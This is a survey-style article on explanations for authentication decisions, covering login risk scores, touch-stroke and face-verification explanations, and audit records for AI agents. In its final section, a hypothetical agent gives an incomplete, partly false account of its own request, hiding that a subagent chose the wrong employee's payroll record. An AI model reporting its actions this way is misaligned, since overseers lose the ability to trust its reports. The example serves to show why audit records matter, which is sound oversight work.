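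The example also lists the facts behind each number, such as that the device is not in the company's register. If Fok and Weld are right, these facts would probably help a reviewer more than the numbers, because the reviewer can check them. A system could also display them without calculating any attribution.

The attribution might help a reviewer recognize false alarms. According to Pandey and colleagues, about 38% of these came from legitimate travel, 31% from automated software deployment and 21% from administrators working after hours. A reviewer could check all three against records outside the model, such as travel bookings and maintenance schedules. In the simulation, registering such activity in advance lowered the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. Pandey and colleagues did not measure whether a reviewer with the attribution would have identified the same cases.

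The system detected 91.0% of attack sessions overall but only 83.9% of those in which the attacker had studied and imitated the user's habits. In the 45 sessions it missed, the country, network reputation and hour all looked normal, and the request rate was only slightly raised. An attribution for one of these sessions would have listed mostly factors that made it look legitimate. All 45 fell within the first week of the user's recorded history, so a note that the system had little data on the user might have helped a reviewer more.

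Pandey and colleagues also compared SHAP with LIME. The two methods gave the same three most influential features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases. But LIME explained the Isolation Forest while SHAP explained XGBoost, so the comparison mixes differences between the methods with differences between the models. The synthetic attacks also relied heavily on a few features, which makes agreement on the top three more likely.

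In the remaining 43 cases (8.6%), a small change altered the explanation. Most were sessions in which device trust and request rate had nearly equal SHAP values, so a slight disturbance could reverse their order. If the reviewer sees only the top three features, such a reversal can replace one of them with another, even though the model's assessment has barely changed.

A small change in the input can also change the score itself. The hour is a yes-or-no feature in this system, so for the user in the example, logging in at 18:01 instead of 17:59 would add 18 points. An attribution that jumped by the same amount would be faithful, because it would match the change in the model's score. A reviewer might well think that two minutes should not matter that much, and the explanation would have exposed a questionable rule.

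Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication*, used data closer to real logins. Their source, *Login Data Set for Risk-Based Authentication* (2022), contains more than 33 million synthesised login attempts, modelled on the behaviour of 3.3 million users of a Norwegian service. Their system averages the probabilities of account takeover from gradient boosting, support vector machine and XGBoost models. It then classifies the average as low, medium or high risk and, respectively, allows the login, asks for more proof or denies it.

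On a sample of two million logins, the combined model reached 97.77% accuracy. Of the 400,000 logins set aside for testing, the final settings allowed 349,923, required more proof for 48,849 (about one in eight) and denied 1,228. In the last adjustment of the cut-offs, Sasikumar and Nagarajan looked for settings whose decisions agreed with the earlier ones. They count the resulting fall in denials as an improvement, but the totals can't show whether the newly allowed logins were genuine.

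They then applied SHAP's method for decision trees to 5,000 cases. The support vector machine is not built from trees, so this method can't account for its part in the combined probability. Their worked example is a normal login with a starting value of −12.494 and a final output of −12.444. The listed contributions are all negative and add up to −0.09, which would put the output at −12.584. Features missing from the list would have to contribute a net +0.14 to reach the stated output, a larger effect than that of all the listed features combined.

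Even without this gap, the example would tell a reviewer little. If the values are log-odds, as they usually are for boosted trees, the login's estimated chance of being a takeover rose from about 3.7 in a million to about 3.9 in a million. The listed features include three cities, although a login comes from only one. The model represents each city as a separate yes-or-no feature, so SHAP can attribute part of the score to a city the user was *not* in. A reviewer who did not know this could easily misread the display.

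Sasikumar and Nagarajan tested how their model responds to disturbed inputs. Random noise lowered accuracy to 96.12% at the smaller setting and 94.68% at the larger one, and blanking out a tenth of the features lowered it to 95.21%. These figures measure only the accuracy of the decisions, so they do not show whether the attributions changed, and attributions could change considerably while the decisions stayed the same.

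### Demonstrations on touch strokes

Some phones and apps could keep checking a user after login by analysing how they swipe. Mohd Nizam, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Authentication Through Touch Stroke Analysis with Explainable AI (xAI)*, collected 48,000 strokes from 150 people reading news and answering questionnaires on Android phones. The features included the length, speed and pressure of each stroke. A random tree model identified users with 97.07% accuracy, and a small neural network reached 96.21%. Each person took part in only one session, so the results don't show whether the models would still recognise them a week later.

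The proposed system updates a trust score after every stroke:

new trust = 0.3 × (probability that the stroke is the user's) + 0.7 × (previous trust)

The phone asks for a password after three consecutive trust scores below a threshold. Suppose Dana's score is 0.90, the threshold is 0.60, and her sister picks up the phone. If each of the sister's strokes has a 0.20 probability of being Dana's, the score falls to 0.69, 0.54, 0.44 and 0.37, and the phone asks for a password after the fourth stroke. An explanation of the fourth stroke alone would be incomplete because the request also depended on the earlier strokes.

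Mohd Nizam and colleagues applied both SHAP and LIME. According to SHAP, the random tree relied most on stroke length, while the neural network relied most on speed and pressure. The two models had nearly the same accuracy. An explanation of either one describes how that model tells people apart, so a reviewer should not take it as a general description of what makes Dana's swipes recognisable.

The two methods also ranked different features first for the neural network. SHAP's top feature was speed halfway through the stroke, and LIME's was the shortest pause between strokes. This is weak evidence that the methods disagree, because the SHAP results describe the model's behaviour over many strokes and the LIME results describe a single case. The features named in the paper's summary of the LIME results also don't match its detailed list.

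Ramalingam and colleagues used an existing collection of strokes from 71 people, recorded over four weeks on eight devices. Their random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right about 91% of the time when people held the device upright and 83% when they held it sideways. They compared SHAP with the forest's built-in measure of which features matter. Both generally ranked swipe distance, finger area and pressure highly, but in different orders. Here the model was the same, so the differences came from the measures. The rankings were again averages over many strokes.

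This study also came closest to using explanations to investigate errors. Ramalingam and colleagues examined two swipes that the model identified correctly and two that it assigned to the wrong person. They suggest that comparing such cases can show why the model made a mistake, for instance because a user swiped unusually or much like someone else.

In their examples, the five largest positive contributions summed to 0.23 for the correct upright swipe and 0.13 for the wrong one. For the sideways swipes, the sums were 0.64 for the correct one and 0.48 for the wrong one. These totals tell a reviewer little beyond the model's score. SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its starting point, so a low total mostly reflects the model's uncertainty, which the score already shows. The largest single contribution, 0.25 for acceleration, came from a wrong identification,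 so a large contribution did not guarantee a correct answer. Four swipes are too few to establish any pattern, and the researchers already knew which answers were wrong.

None of these four studies tested whether explanations help a reviewer find wrong decisions. Pandey and colleagues, Sasikumar and Nagarajan, and both touch-stroke teams interpreted the explanations they produced themselves. Their claims about trust, transparency and better decisions still need to be tested in an experiment with reviewers, and the studies provide no values for *h* or *f*.

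### Explanations in investigations and payments

Drew and colleagues report on a system in use at CrowdStrike. It sends the highest-scoring sessions to investigators and explains them with risk scores for each data source, the risk factors behind those scores, SHAP values for the anomaly score and a list of notable events in the session. The system covered 35% more known cases of abuse than the earlier rules, with 30% fewer alerts a month. These gains are for the whole system, and the explanations may have contributed little to them.

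Investigators also noticed patterns behind false alarms in the explained features, which led to changes in the system. An investigator who sees the same harmless feature ranked near the top in twenty false alarms has learned something about the model, even if the attributions could not settle any of the twenty cases. This experience supports Fok and Weld's suggestion that explanations may suit auditors better than reviewers of individual decisions, although an account of this kind can't show how many of the patterns investigators would have found without SHAP.

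When a decision combines learned and rule-based checks, an attribution for the learned model explains only part of it. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, built a system that approves, rejects or sends for review the payments that AI agents request. A learned model estimates the risk of fraud, and separate controls check the agent's identity, spending limit and scope of authority. SHAP explains the fraud estimate and plays no part in the decision. If an agent with a $200 limit tries to spend $500, the SHAP values might describe an ordinary purchase, so the reviewer would need to see the limit as well.

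Ogunsusi tested the system on synthetic transactions with simulated agents. It caught every case of malicious delegation and every request outside an agent's authority, but only 72.27% of cases where an attacker had taken over or manipulated a legitimate agent. A compromised agent can have a valid identity and act within its limits, so the decision may depend on the learned score. A reviewer would have to rely most on the attribution in these cases.

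A language model can give a written reason instead of a list of numbers. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) tested a check in which people identify themselves by blowing on their phones. A language model receives comparisons between the new sound and the user's earlier samples, then returns "accept" or "reject" with a justification. With 50 participants, the better language-model version reached 99.46% accuracy, against 99.09% for a fixed threshold, or about four fewer errors per 1,000 attempts.

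Here the same model produces both the decision and the reason, which avoids the mismatch in the AWS system, where SHAP explained a separate model. The reason could still misrepresent how the model reached its decision. The improvement in accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the decisions.

### What explanations disclose, and to whom

Explanations can mislead by design as well as by accident. Sasikumar and Nagarajan cite a survey warning that attackers can target explanation systems. An organisation could also give acceptable reasons for decisions made on other grounds. An auditor can use the audit record to check the decision independently of the explanation.

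An accurate explanation creates a different risk, because it can reveal to outsiders what information a check uses. Drew and colleagues withheld some details of their features from their publication so that attackers could not use those details to evade the system. Mohd Nizam and colleagues similarly warn that too much detail could reveal a model's boundary between a user and an impostor.

The usual response is to show different amounts of detail to different people. A reviewer might see every feature, its value and its share of the score, while the person refused access sees a short summary. Mohd Nizam and colleagues propose messages such as "Verification failed due to irregular swipe speed", without the measurements behind them. Even these messages name a feature, so a more cautious service might say only that it could not verify the user.

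That caution makes it harder for the person refused to fix the problem. Suppose Dana has a bandaged thumb. A message about swipe speed would tell her what had gone wrong, and she could use her password or explain the problem to the help desk. With the vaguer message, she might keep swiping until the phone locked her out. If the cause was a mistake in the company's records, such as a new laptop that nobody had registered, she wouldn't know to mention the laptop and couldn't challenge the record.

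The reviewer would see an unregistered device in the attribution but might not know it was Dana's laptop, and Dana would not know that the laptop mattered. The reviewer can ask her open questions, such as which device she is using and when she received it, and compare her answers with the company's purchase records. This keeps the details of the check private, but it takes the reviewer's time and makes Dana wait for an appeal that a clearer message might have made unnecessary.

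## Explaining face verification: scores, heatmaps and written descriptions

Login risk models have named inputs, but a face-matching model works with pixels, and a reviewer could not make sense of a list of thousands of pixel contributions. Explanations of face matches therefore either colour regions of the photographs in a heatmap or describe the faces in words. Developers usually test the heatmaps against the model and the descriptions against reference texts, but neither test measures whether a reviewer would notice an impostor.

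### From two photographs to one score

Face verification asks whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a vector, typically a list of 512 numbers. Its training pushes photographs of one person towards vectors that point in similar directions. The system then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

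Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The system accepts the pair if the similarity reaches the threshold.

Most heatmap methods began in image classification, where a model takes one picture and outputs a probability for a label such as "cat". The heatmap marks the pixels that raise this probability. Face verification compares two photographs, so the effect of a region in one also depends on the other.

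Suppose a vector had only three numbers and the last one represented a woollen hat, although no single number in a real vector does this. Dana's new photograph, with the hat, gives (2, 1, 2). Hiding the hat changes the vector to (2, 1, 0).

| Dana's new photograph compared with | Vector | Similarity, hat visible | Similarity, hat hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her reference photograph, without a hat | (2, 1, 0) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
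| A stranger in a similar hat | (0, 1, 2) | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Both pairs match at a threshold of 0.60. The hat lowers Dana's similarity to her own photograph but is the only reason she matches the stranger, so no single heatmap of her new photograph could be right for both comparisons.

*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) therefore defines an explanation for each pair. The explanation should mark the regions the model treats as similar if the system accepts the pair, and the regions the model treats as dissimilar if the system refuses it.

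### Hiding random regions

Their method, CorrRISE, needs no access to the inside of the model. In the version that Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, describe, it works as follows:

1. Take two photographs, A and B, of 112 by 112 pixels. Cover parts of A with ten black squares at random positions, each 30 pixels wide.
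2. Calculate the similarity between the covered A and the uncovered B.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random masks, recording each mask and its score.
4. For every pixel of A, calculate the correlation between its visibility (1 if visible, 0 if hidden) and the score.
5. Put the pixels with positive correlations on a map of similar regions and those with negative correlations on a map of dissimilar regions.
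6. Repeat the procedure for B, leaving A uncovered.

The program never covers both photographs at once, because the model can mistake two unrelated faces for a match when both are partly covered.

Four masks are enough to show the calculation:

| Mask | Eyes | Hat | Wall behind | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Visible | Visible | 0.55 |
| 2 | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | 0.65 |
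| 3 | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | 0.35 |
| 4 | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | 0.45 |
| **Correlation with similarity** | **0.89** | **−0.45** | **0** | |

The average score is 0.60 with the eyes visible and 0.40 with them hidden, so the eyes go on the similar map. The hat goes on the dissimilar map because the score is higher without it, and the wall makes no difference to the score.

Heatmaps could look convincing without depending on the model, for example if a program always coloured the middle of the face. To check for this, Lu and colleagues replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, and the maps became nonsensical. The maps therefore depend on the model, but this check can't establish that any particular map is accurate.

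The maps of wrong decisions are more relevant to a reviewer. In one false rejection, the model failed to match a frontal photograph with a profile view of the same person. The dissimilar map highlighted an eye that was hidden in the profile view. A reviewer could reasonably suspect that the pose caused the rejection and ask for another picture. In two false matches between people who looked alike, the maps marked the nose and mouth as similar and showed no significant dissimilar region. If Dana's sister unlocked the phone, a map like this would give the reviewer no reason to question the match.

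In another example, the models ArcFace and AdaFace compared the same photographs of two different people. ArcFace wrongly matched them, while AdaFace correctly told them apart. CorrRISE's maps showed strong similarities for ArcFace and strong differences for AdaFace. Both maps might be faithful to the models, but a reviewer who saw only ArcFace's map would have had no hint of the mistake.

CorrRISE is also weaker at finding differences than similarities. If two faces already have a low similarity score, hiding part of one barely changes it, so there is little variation to correlate with the hidden regions. This affects refusals, the decisions that a dissimilar map is supposed to explain.

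As a remedy, Lu and colleagues added a second comparison for each mask. The program builds a composite that shows B's face everywhere except in the masked squares, where it shows A's. If those squares contain the main differences between the faces, the composite's similarity to B falls noticeably. The new score is:

new score = similarity(covered A, B) + λ × similarity(composite, B)

where λ = (*s* − 1)/(*s* + 1) and *s* is the original similarity of the pair. For a pair with a similarity of 0.20, λ is about −0.67, while for an identical pair it is 0. The correction therefore matters most where the original method is weakest. It improved the dissimilar maps but did not make them the best on every measure.

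### Scoring a map by deleting and inserting pixels

Lu and colleagues score maps with two tests. In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by importance, hides the top few per cent in every test photograph and measures the model's accuracy again, then repeats this with more pixels hidden. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage hidden. A low score is good, because accuracy should fall quickly if the map has found the pixels that matter. The insertion test starts with blank images and adds the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

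On matching pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs, CorrRISE scored 23.4% for deletion and 87.2% for insertion. RISE, the classification method it builds on, scored 34.5% and 82.8%. On non-matching pairs, CorrRISE's deletion score was 79.6% without the correction and 63.7% with it. A method that traces the score back through the network had a deletion score of 45.0%.

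A good score is evidence that the marked pixels matter to the model. However, hiding them also makes the picture unlike the photographs the model was trained on, which may cause some of the fall in accuracy. CorrRISE may also have an advantage in these tests because it builds its maps by hiding pixels. A good score also does not show that the model was right to rely on those pixels. A map of the sister's face could score very well, because covering the features she shares with Dana would quickly end the false match.

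The scores also need a baseline. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on random maps, measuring changes in similarity instead of accuracy. Random maps scored 0.658 on both tests for LFW. A published method, xSSAB, scored 0.660 for insertion, about the same as random, but its deletion score of 0.481 was clearly better. Another method, xFace, did much better on average, scoring 0.787 for insertion and 0.282 for deletion, but fell to chance level on some individual pairs. A reviewer sees one map at a time, so a good average is only limited evidence that a particular map is reliable.

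Williford, May and Byrne, in *Explainable Face Recognition*, devised a test for heatmaps with a known answer. They used software to alter one region of a face, such as the nose, until the model treated the result as a different person. A good heatmap should mark the altered region, because only that region can distinguish the two identities. They then replaced the marked pixels in the original face with those from the altered face and checked whether the model switched to the new identity.

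With the best method and one of the models, the identity switched in 81.6% of cases when the map could wrongly mark 5% of the unaltered pixels, and in 43.8% when it could wrongly mark only 1%. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a deletion score alone. But Williford and colleagues acknowledge that real lookalikes seldom differ in one compact feature, so the test is easier than the sister's case.

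### Building the explanation into the score

Ozturk and colleagues designed a model whose score is a sum of local comparisons. One version divides each face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, gives each patch its own vector, and averages these to get the vector for the whole face. The similarity of two faces is then the sum of the products for all 1,089 (33 × 33) pairs of patches, divided by a factor for the vectors' lengths. The pairs' contributions account for the whole score, so there is no need to estimate them afterwards.

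This barely reduced accuracy. The model averaged 95.07% across seven test collections, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace trained on the same data. It also beat the other methods on the insertion and deletion tests. Calculating the result took 0.29 seconds on an ordinary processor, while one xFace explanation took 61 seconds, about as long as a busy reviewer might have for the whole case.

A heatmap still shows only part of the calculation. In a dataset that compares frontal and profile views, only 20.3% of patches had their closest match at the same position in the other photograph. A patch on Dana's cheek might therefore be bright because it resembles a different part of the second image. A neural network also produces each patch's vector, so the reviewer can see which patches the model rated as similar but not which features made them similar.

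### Turning distance into confidence

A similarity score is not a probability, and the same score can mean different things for different models. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (Knoche, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity and runs from 0 to 2. One model in the paper has a threshold of about 0.2, far from the middle of that range. A reviewer who knew only the range could easily misjudge how close a case was to the threshold.

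They propose a confidence score based on pairs whose true identities are known. A program sorts these pairs into 400 distance bands and finds the share in each band that show the same person. It then fits an S-shaped curve, *c*(*d*), to those shares. For a new pair at distance *d*, the confidence is *c*(*d*) if the system accepts the pair and 1 − *c*(*d*) if it rejects it.

Dana's sister has a similarity of 0.63, so her distance is 0.37. If 70 of 100 known pairs near that distance were genuine, the system would report 70% confidence. If that figure is accurate for the cases a reviewer receives, 30% of those acceptances are wrong. To reduce errors, reviewers would then need to be only about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The score could therefore help a company choose which cases to send for review.

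The figure depends heavily on the mix of known pairs. Suppose half of them were impostor pairs but, in use, only one attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor. An attempt with the same distance would then come from a genuine user more than 99.9% of the time. If most impostors were relatives of the user, that estimate would be too high. Knoche and colleagues say that a system for real use needs its own validation data, and the example shows why those data should resemble the attempts the system will face.

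They also produced heatmaps by sliding a square across the photographs. The square's size strongly affected the maps, and its colour and edge sharpness also made a difference. As a check, they copied parts of one face onto the other, and the maps correctly marked the copied regions as similar. They warn that their method can't detect global similarities, such as skin colour or face shape.

### Descriptions written to fit the answer

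A sentence such as "the nose is wider in the second photograph" is easier to check than a coloured patch on a heatmap, because it makes a claim about what is visible. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can write such sentences. *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, January 2026) presents a model built for face verification. The model passes two photographs through a face-recognition network, combines the results and feeds them to a small language model, GPT-2, which writes the comparison.

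VerLM learned from text about 79,771 pairs of photographs, of which 7,689 showed the same person. A Llama model first described each face separately. It then received the two descriptions and the correct answer, with instructions to summarise the similarities and differences and explain the answer. Llama therefore based the summary on captions and had the answer before it wrote the reasons.

The published examples show the effect. In one matching pair, the only difference the text mentions is "the level of detail regarding facial hair", which sounds like a difference between captions rather than faces. In another matching pair, the text attributes a difference in eye colour to lighting or grooming, yet for a non-matching pair it treats such a difference as evidence of two people. Hannan and colleagues say that human annotators later verified the explanations, but a model trained on such text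 could still learn to produce reasons to suit either answer.

Hannan and colleagues' evaluation can't settle this, because it compares VerLM's text with Llama's. VerLM scored higher than two other designs on three measures of overlap in wording or meaning. In one example, Llama's text described both faces as heart-shaped, while VerLM's described one as round and the other as heart-shaped. VerLM's text concluded that the people were different, while Llama's listed similarities and differences without a conclusion. They leave testing usefulness and faithfulness with people to future work.

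### Combining several models' descriptions

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, August 2026) tested four general-purpose models on 200,000 pairs of photographs from LFW, half of them genuine. Each model had to give a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. A third model then received the answers of two models and made the final decision. In some versions, it also received the justifications, the photographs or both.

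The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The table's last column uses a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000, the limit in NIST's guidelines. For each kind of combination, the table shows the version with the lowest equal error rate.

| System | Equal error rate | Genuine pairs refused at the strict threshold |
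|---|---|---|
| MagFace, a conventional face matcher | 5.57% | 6.20% |
| Gemma, the best single language model | 1.30% | 21.38% |
| Third model sees two scores | 1.17% | 22.02% |
| Scores and justifications | 1.22% | 22.01% |
| Scores and photographs | 1.08% | 27.59% |
| Scores, justifications and photographs | 1.06% | 30.52% |

The justifications added little accuracy. They slightly raised the lowest equal error rate when the third model had no photographs and slightly lowered it when the model had them. At the strict threshold, every language-model system in the table refused more than a fifth of genuine pairs, although NIST recommends refusing fewer than 5%. One likely reason is that the single models gave scores mostly in steps of 0.05, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

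The conventional result also looks odd. Lu and colleagues measured 99.83% accuracy for MagFace on LFW, although perhaps with different pairs. In this test, the share of genuine pairs that MagFace rejected barely changed as the threshold became stricter, as if about 6% of them scored too low to pass at any setting. Faulty cropping could cause this, because some of the photographs contain several people. Gemma's apparent advantage may therefore be partly due to how Estrada-Real and colleagues prepared the images.

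The justifications were more useful for understanding certain mistakes. In one genuine pair, two models rejected the match, and one model's justification described the faces as those of a man and a woman. The first photograph also showed a second person, who may have misled the models. A reviewer who read the justification could quickly see that it did not fit the intended face, which a score alone would not have shown.

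The deciding model's responses sometimes identified the same problem. For one crowded image pair, Gemma wrote that the other two models had compared the wrong people, but it still lowered its own score to reflect their answers. In another case, Ovis, one of the four models, compared two people within the same photograph.

When the faces were alike, the written description supported the error. Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues judged this explanation specific and grounded in the images, even though the decision was wrong. They inspected a small number of difficult cases themselves and did not test whether other people would catch the errors.

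### Correct matches with unsupported details

Descriptions can also be wrong when the decision is right. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) examined this in March in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 10,000 pairs, half of them genuine, from IJB-S, a collection with surveillance imagery and extreme head poses. The models could answer "match", "non-match" or "uncertain".

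The experiment used four kinds of prompt. The first contained the photographs and the correct answer, mainly to produce reference explanations. The second contained only the photographs. The third added similarity scores from conventional face-recognition systems, and the fourth also added those systems' accept-or-reject decisions, which used a threshold allowing one false match in 10,000.

| System and information supplied | Genuine pairs matched | Impostor pairs rejected |
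|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with scores | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o, with scores and decisions | 75.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with scores and decisions | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Commercial face matcher | 99.69% | 100% |

Supplying the decisions helped GPT-4o reject impostors, but it still labelled many genuine pairs "uncertain". It made errors on genuine pairs even when the prompt contained the correct answer. Gemini accepted 6.1% of impostor pairs, about 300 of the 5,000, while the commercial system accepted none. Newer language models may well do better, but these results give a company no reason to let either model make the decision.

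The company could instead use the commercial system to make the decision and a language model to explain it. The explanation would come from a different model than the decision, as in the AWS system. GPT-4o would be given the result and could look for resemblances that fit it, but it would have no access to what produced the score.

Sony and colleagues found that explanations often relied on facial details that the photographs did not support, even when the decision was correct. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile view with a frontal view, citing a broad forehead, a prominent jaw and similar noses, ears and eyes. Sony and colleagues marked parts of this explanation as unverifiable from the two pictures. They call the problem frequent but do not count how many explanations contained unsupported details.

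Their numerical measure addresses a different property. They first collected GPT-4o's explanations for 13,200 pairs from another dataset, with the correct answers supplied, and discarded 23 that were undecided. A program turned each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, compressed it and fitted one statistical distribution to the texts about genuine pairs and another to the texts about impostor pairs. For a new explanation *z*, the likelihood ratio is:

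Λ(*z*) = *P*(*z* | genuine) / *P*(*z* | impostor)

A likelihood ratio (Λ) of 4 means the wording is four times as probable under the distribution for genuine pairs as under the one for impostor pairs. The formula Λ/(1 + Λ) converts this to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.80. Explanations separated genuine from impostor pairs better when they were written with both scores and decisions than when they were written from photographs alone or with scores only.

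Sony and colleagues also measured how distinctly the two groups of texts clustered, using a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.22 when GPT-4o had only the photographs, 0.25 with scores and decisions, and 0.30 when it knew the correct answer. With scores but no decisions it fell to 0.18, so extra information did not always make the explanations more distinct.

A high score means an explanation reads like other explanations of matches. A model given the conventional system's finding of a match might produce such text without relying much on the face images. Sony and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy and that consistently worded explanations can still contain invented details. Their strongest evidence about unsupported details therefore comes from reading the explanations, not from the likelihood ratios.

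### Where an imperfect explanation sends the reviewer

An imperfect explanation may still help, because the reviewer has the photographs too. A rough heatmap can direct attention to the right area, and a reviewer can check a sentence about an ear by looking at the ear. This fits the argument by Guo and colleagues that an explanation can help people use information they already have. The case for imperfect explanations is most convincing for false rejections and crowded photographs, where a map that highlights a hat, or a sentence about the wrong person, gives the reviewer a specific reason to look again.

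The case for heatmaps is less convincing for false acceptances. Williford and colleagues report that maps of a single pair mostly highlight the eyes and nose, where a reviewer would probably look anyway. For a lookalike, the map also highlights features the two people share. If the sister has a mole that Dana lacks and the model ignored it, even a map that explained the model's decision perfectly would direct the reviewer away from the best evidence.

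Unsupported sentences are also a problem because checking each one takes time, and reviewers may not try. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers judged AI-written statements about general images, with up to 15 seconds for each. The median response to one hard-to-spot error took only 2.3 seconds, which suggests that many people accepted the statement without checking it carefully. Reviewers might be just as quick to accept a claim that two ears look alike, even if hair covers one of them.

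Several of these research groups expect their explanations to help people but haven't tested this. Lu and colleagues say that the maps should aid later decisions, and Estrada-Real and colleagues expect the justifications to help auditors. Knoche and colleagues had the most specific plan, which was to select difficult pairs using the confidence score and show people their heatmaps, but they left the experiment to future work. A fair version of that experiment would also give some reviewers random heatmaps, like the random highlighting in the hotel-review experiment.

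## Explaining an AI agent's request: audit records and the agent's own reasons

A face matcher produces only a number, so developers have to add a second program to explain it. An agent built on a language model can reply in fluent sentences when a reviewer asks why it made a request. The request also leaves certificates, tokens and log entries that other people can check. A reviewer who confuses these records with the agent's reasons may conclude that a request was sensible because its signature is valid, or that it was allowed because the agent gave a good reason for it.

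A reviewer may have four questions about an agent's request:

| Question | Source of the answer | Can someone else repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent was this? | Signed certificate | Yes |
| Who gave it authority? | Signed delegation token | Yes, for a single step |
| Did the request satisfy the policy? | A written rule applied to the request | Yes, with the same rule and facts |
| Why did the agent make the request? | The agent's own account, and inferences from the records | No |

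In their survey *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish auditability, which supports verification, from explainability, which gives users meaningful reasons. They propose storing information for both in a "Minimal Explanation Packet", along with a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. They don't test the packet on a working system or with users.

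### A valid request for the wrong person's record

Suppose Dana asks her agent for the November overtime hours of Ana Silva, who works on her warehouse team and has employee number 4471. The agent has a subagent look up the number. The company directory lists two people as "A. Silva", Ana and Artur, who works in accounts and has number 4417. The subagent returns 4417, and Dana's agent requests that record. The agent's certificate is valid, and its token lets it read overtime hours for anyone at Dana's site, so the payroll service sends back Artur's hours.

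The audit record below is adapted from a sample in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | act-004 |
| Trace | trace-7f2 |
| Parent event | int-001 |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:12:09 |
| Acting party | agent-42 |
| On behalf of | Dana |
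| Service and operation | Payroll, read overtime hours |
| Employee and month | 4417, November 2026 |
| Delegation chain | Dana, agent-42 |
| Permission | Read overtime hours, until 15:00 |

When the reviewer asks for a reason, the agent replies:

> Dana asked for Ana Silva's November overtime. I looked up her employee number and requested only her hours for that month.

| | Reveals | Conceals |
|---|---|---|
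| Audit record | The agent, the person it acted for, its permission and the number it requested | Whose hours Dana wanted, and where 4417 came from |
| Agent's reason | Whose hours Dana wanted, and that a search took place | That the search found two people, that a subagent chose between them, and that the choice was wrong |

A reviewer needs both the audit record and the agent's reason to find the mistake. The reviewer can compare the name in the reason with the number in the record, then look up 4417 in the directory and find that it belongs to Artur. The reason is incomplete and partly false, but it helps because it is verifiable in Fok and Weld's sense. If the agent had replied "I requested the overtime record that the task required", the reviewer would have had no name to compare with the record.

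The row with the employee number is an addition to the draft's sample, which identifies the service and the operation but has no field for the particular item. Without that field, this record would look the same whether the agent had read Ana's hours or Artur's. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders, so a later version could easily include one.

### The audit architecture drafted at the IETF

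The draft describes how an auditor could reconstruct what an agent did, for whom and with what permission. Its purpose is to prove afterwards what happened, and it does not cover blocking a bad request in progress.

In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong, and an ordinary log entry for the purchase won't show that.

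The architecture therefore has each party record its own part. It uses four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Her request for Ana Silva's hours |
| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect | The reading of record 4417 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what limits | The subagent's permission to search the directory |
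| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, and what triggered it | Dana's approval of access to overtime hours |

An *audit context* is sent with each request and links the records. It contains a trace identifier shared by the whole task, a reference to an earlier event, and the identities of the acting party and the person it acts for. The context could be placed inside the access token or in the headers of a web request. No central program has to match the records if every party passes the identifiers on.

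*Attestation* supplies evidence of what was running and how it was configured when a record was made. The evidence ranges from a party's own signature to a report on the machine's state that an outside verifier has appraised. In Dana's case, it could show that the agent ran the approved software, but not that the software chose the right employee.

The *audit store* keeps the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want it to be separate from the agent, because an agent's record of itself can't settle a dispute with an outsider. A *transparency log* lets parties add entries but prevents anyone from quietly removing them, and it issues a receipt for each entry. If the company later denied that anyone had read record 4417, the receipt would prove that an audit record of the reading had existed. Attestation is used to check that a record is authentic, and the log to check that it existed at the time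 claimed. Both are optional in the design.

Finally, an *auditor* compares the records with the user's request and the permissions in force at each moment, without having to trust the agent.

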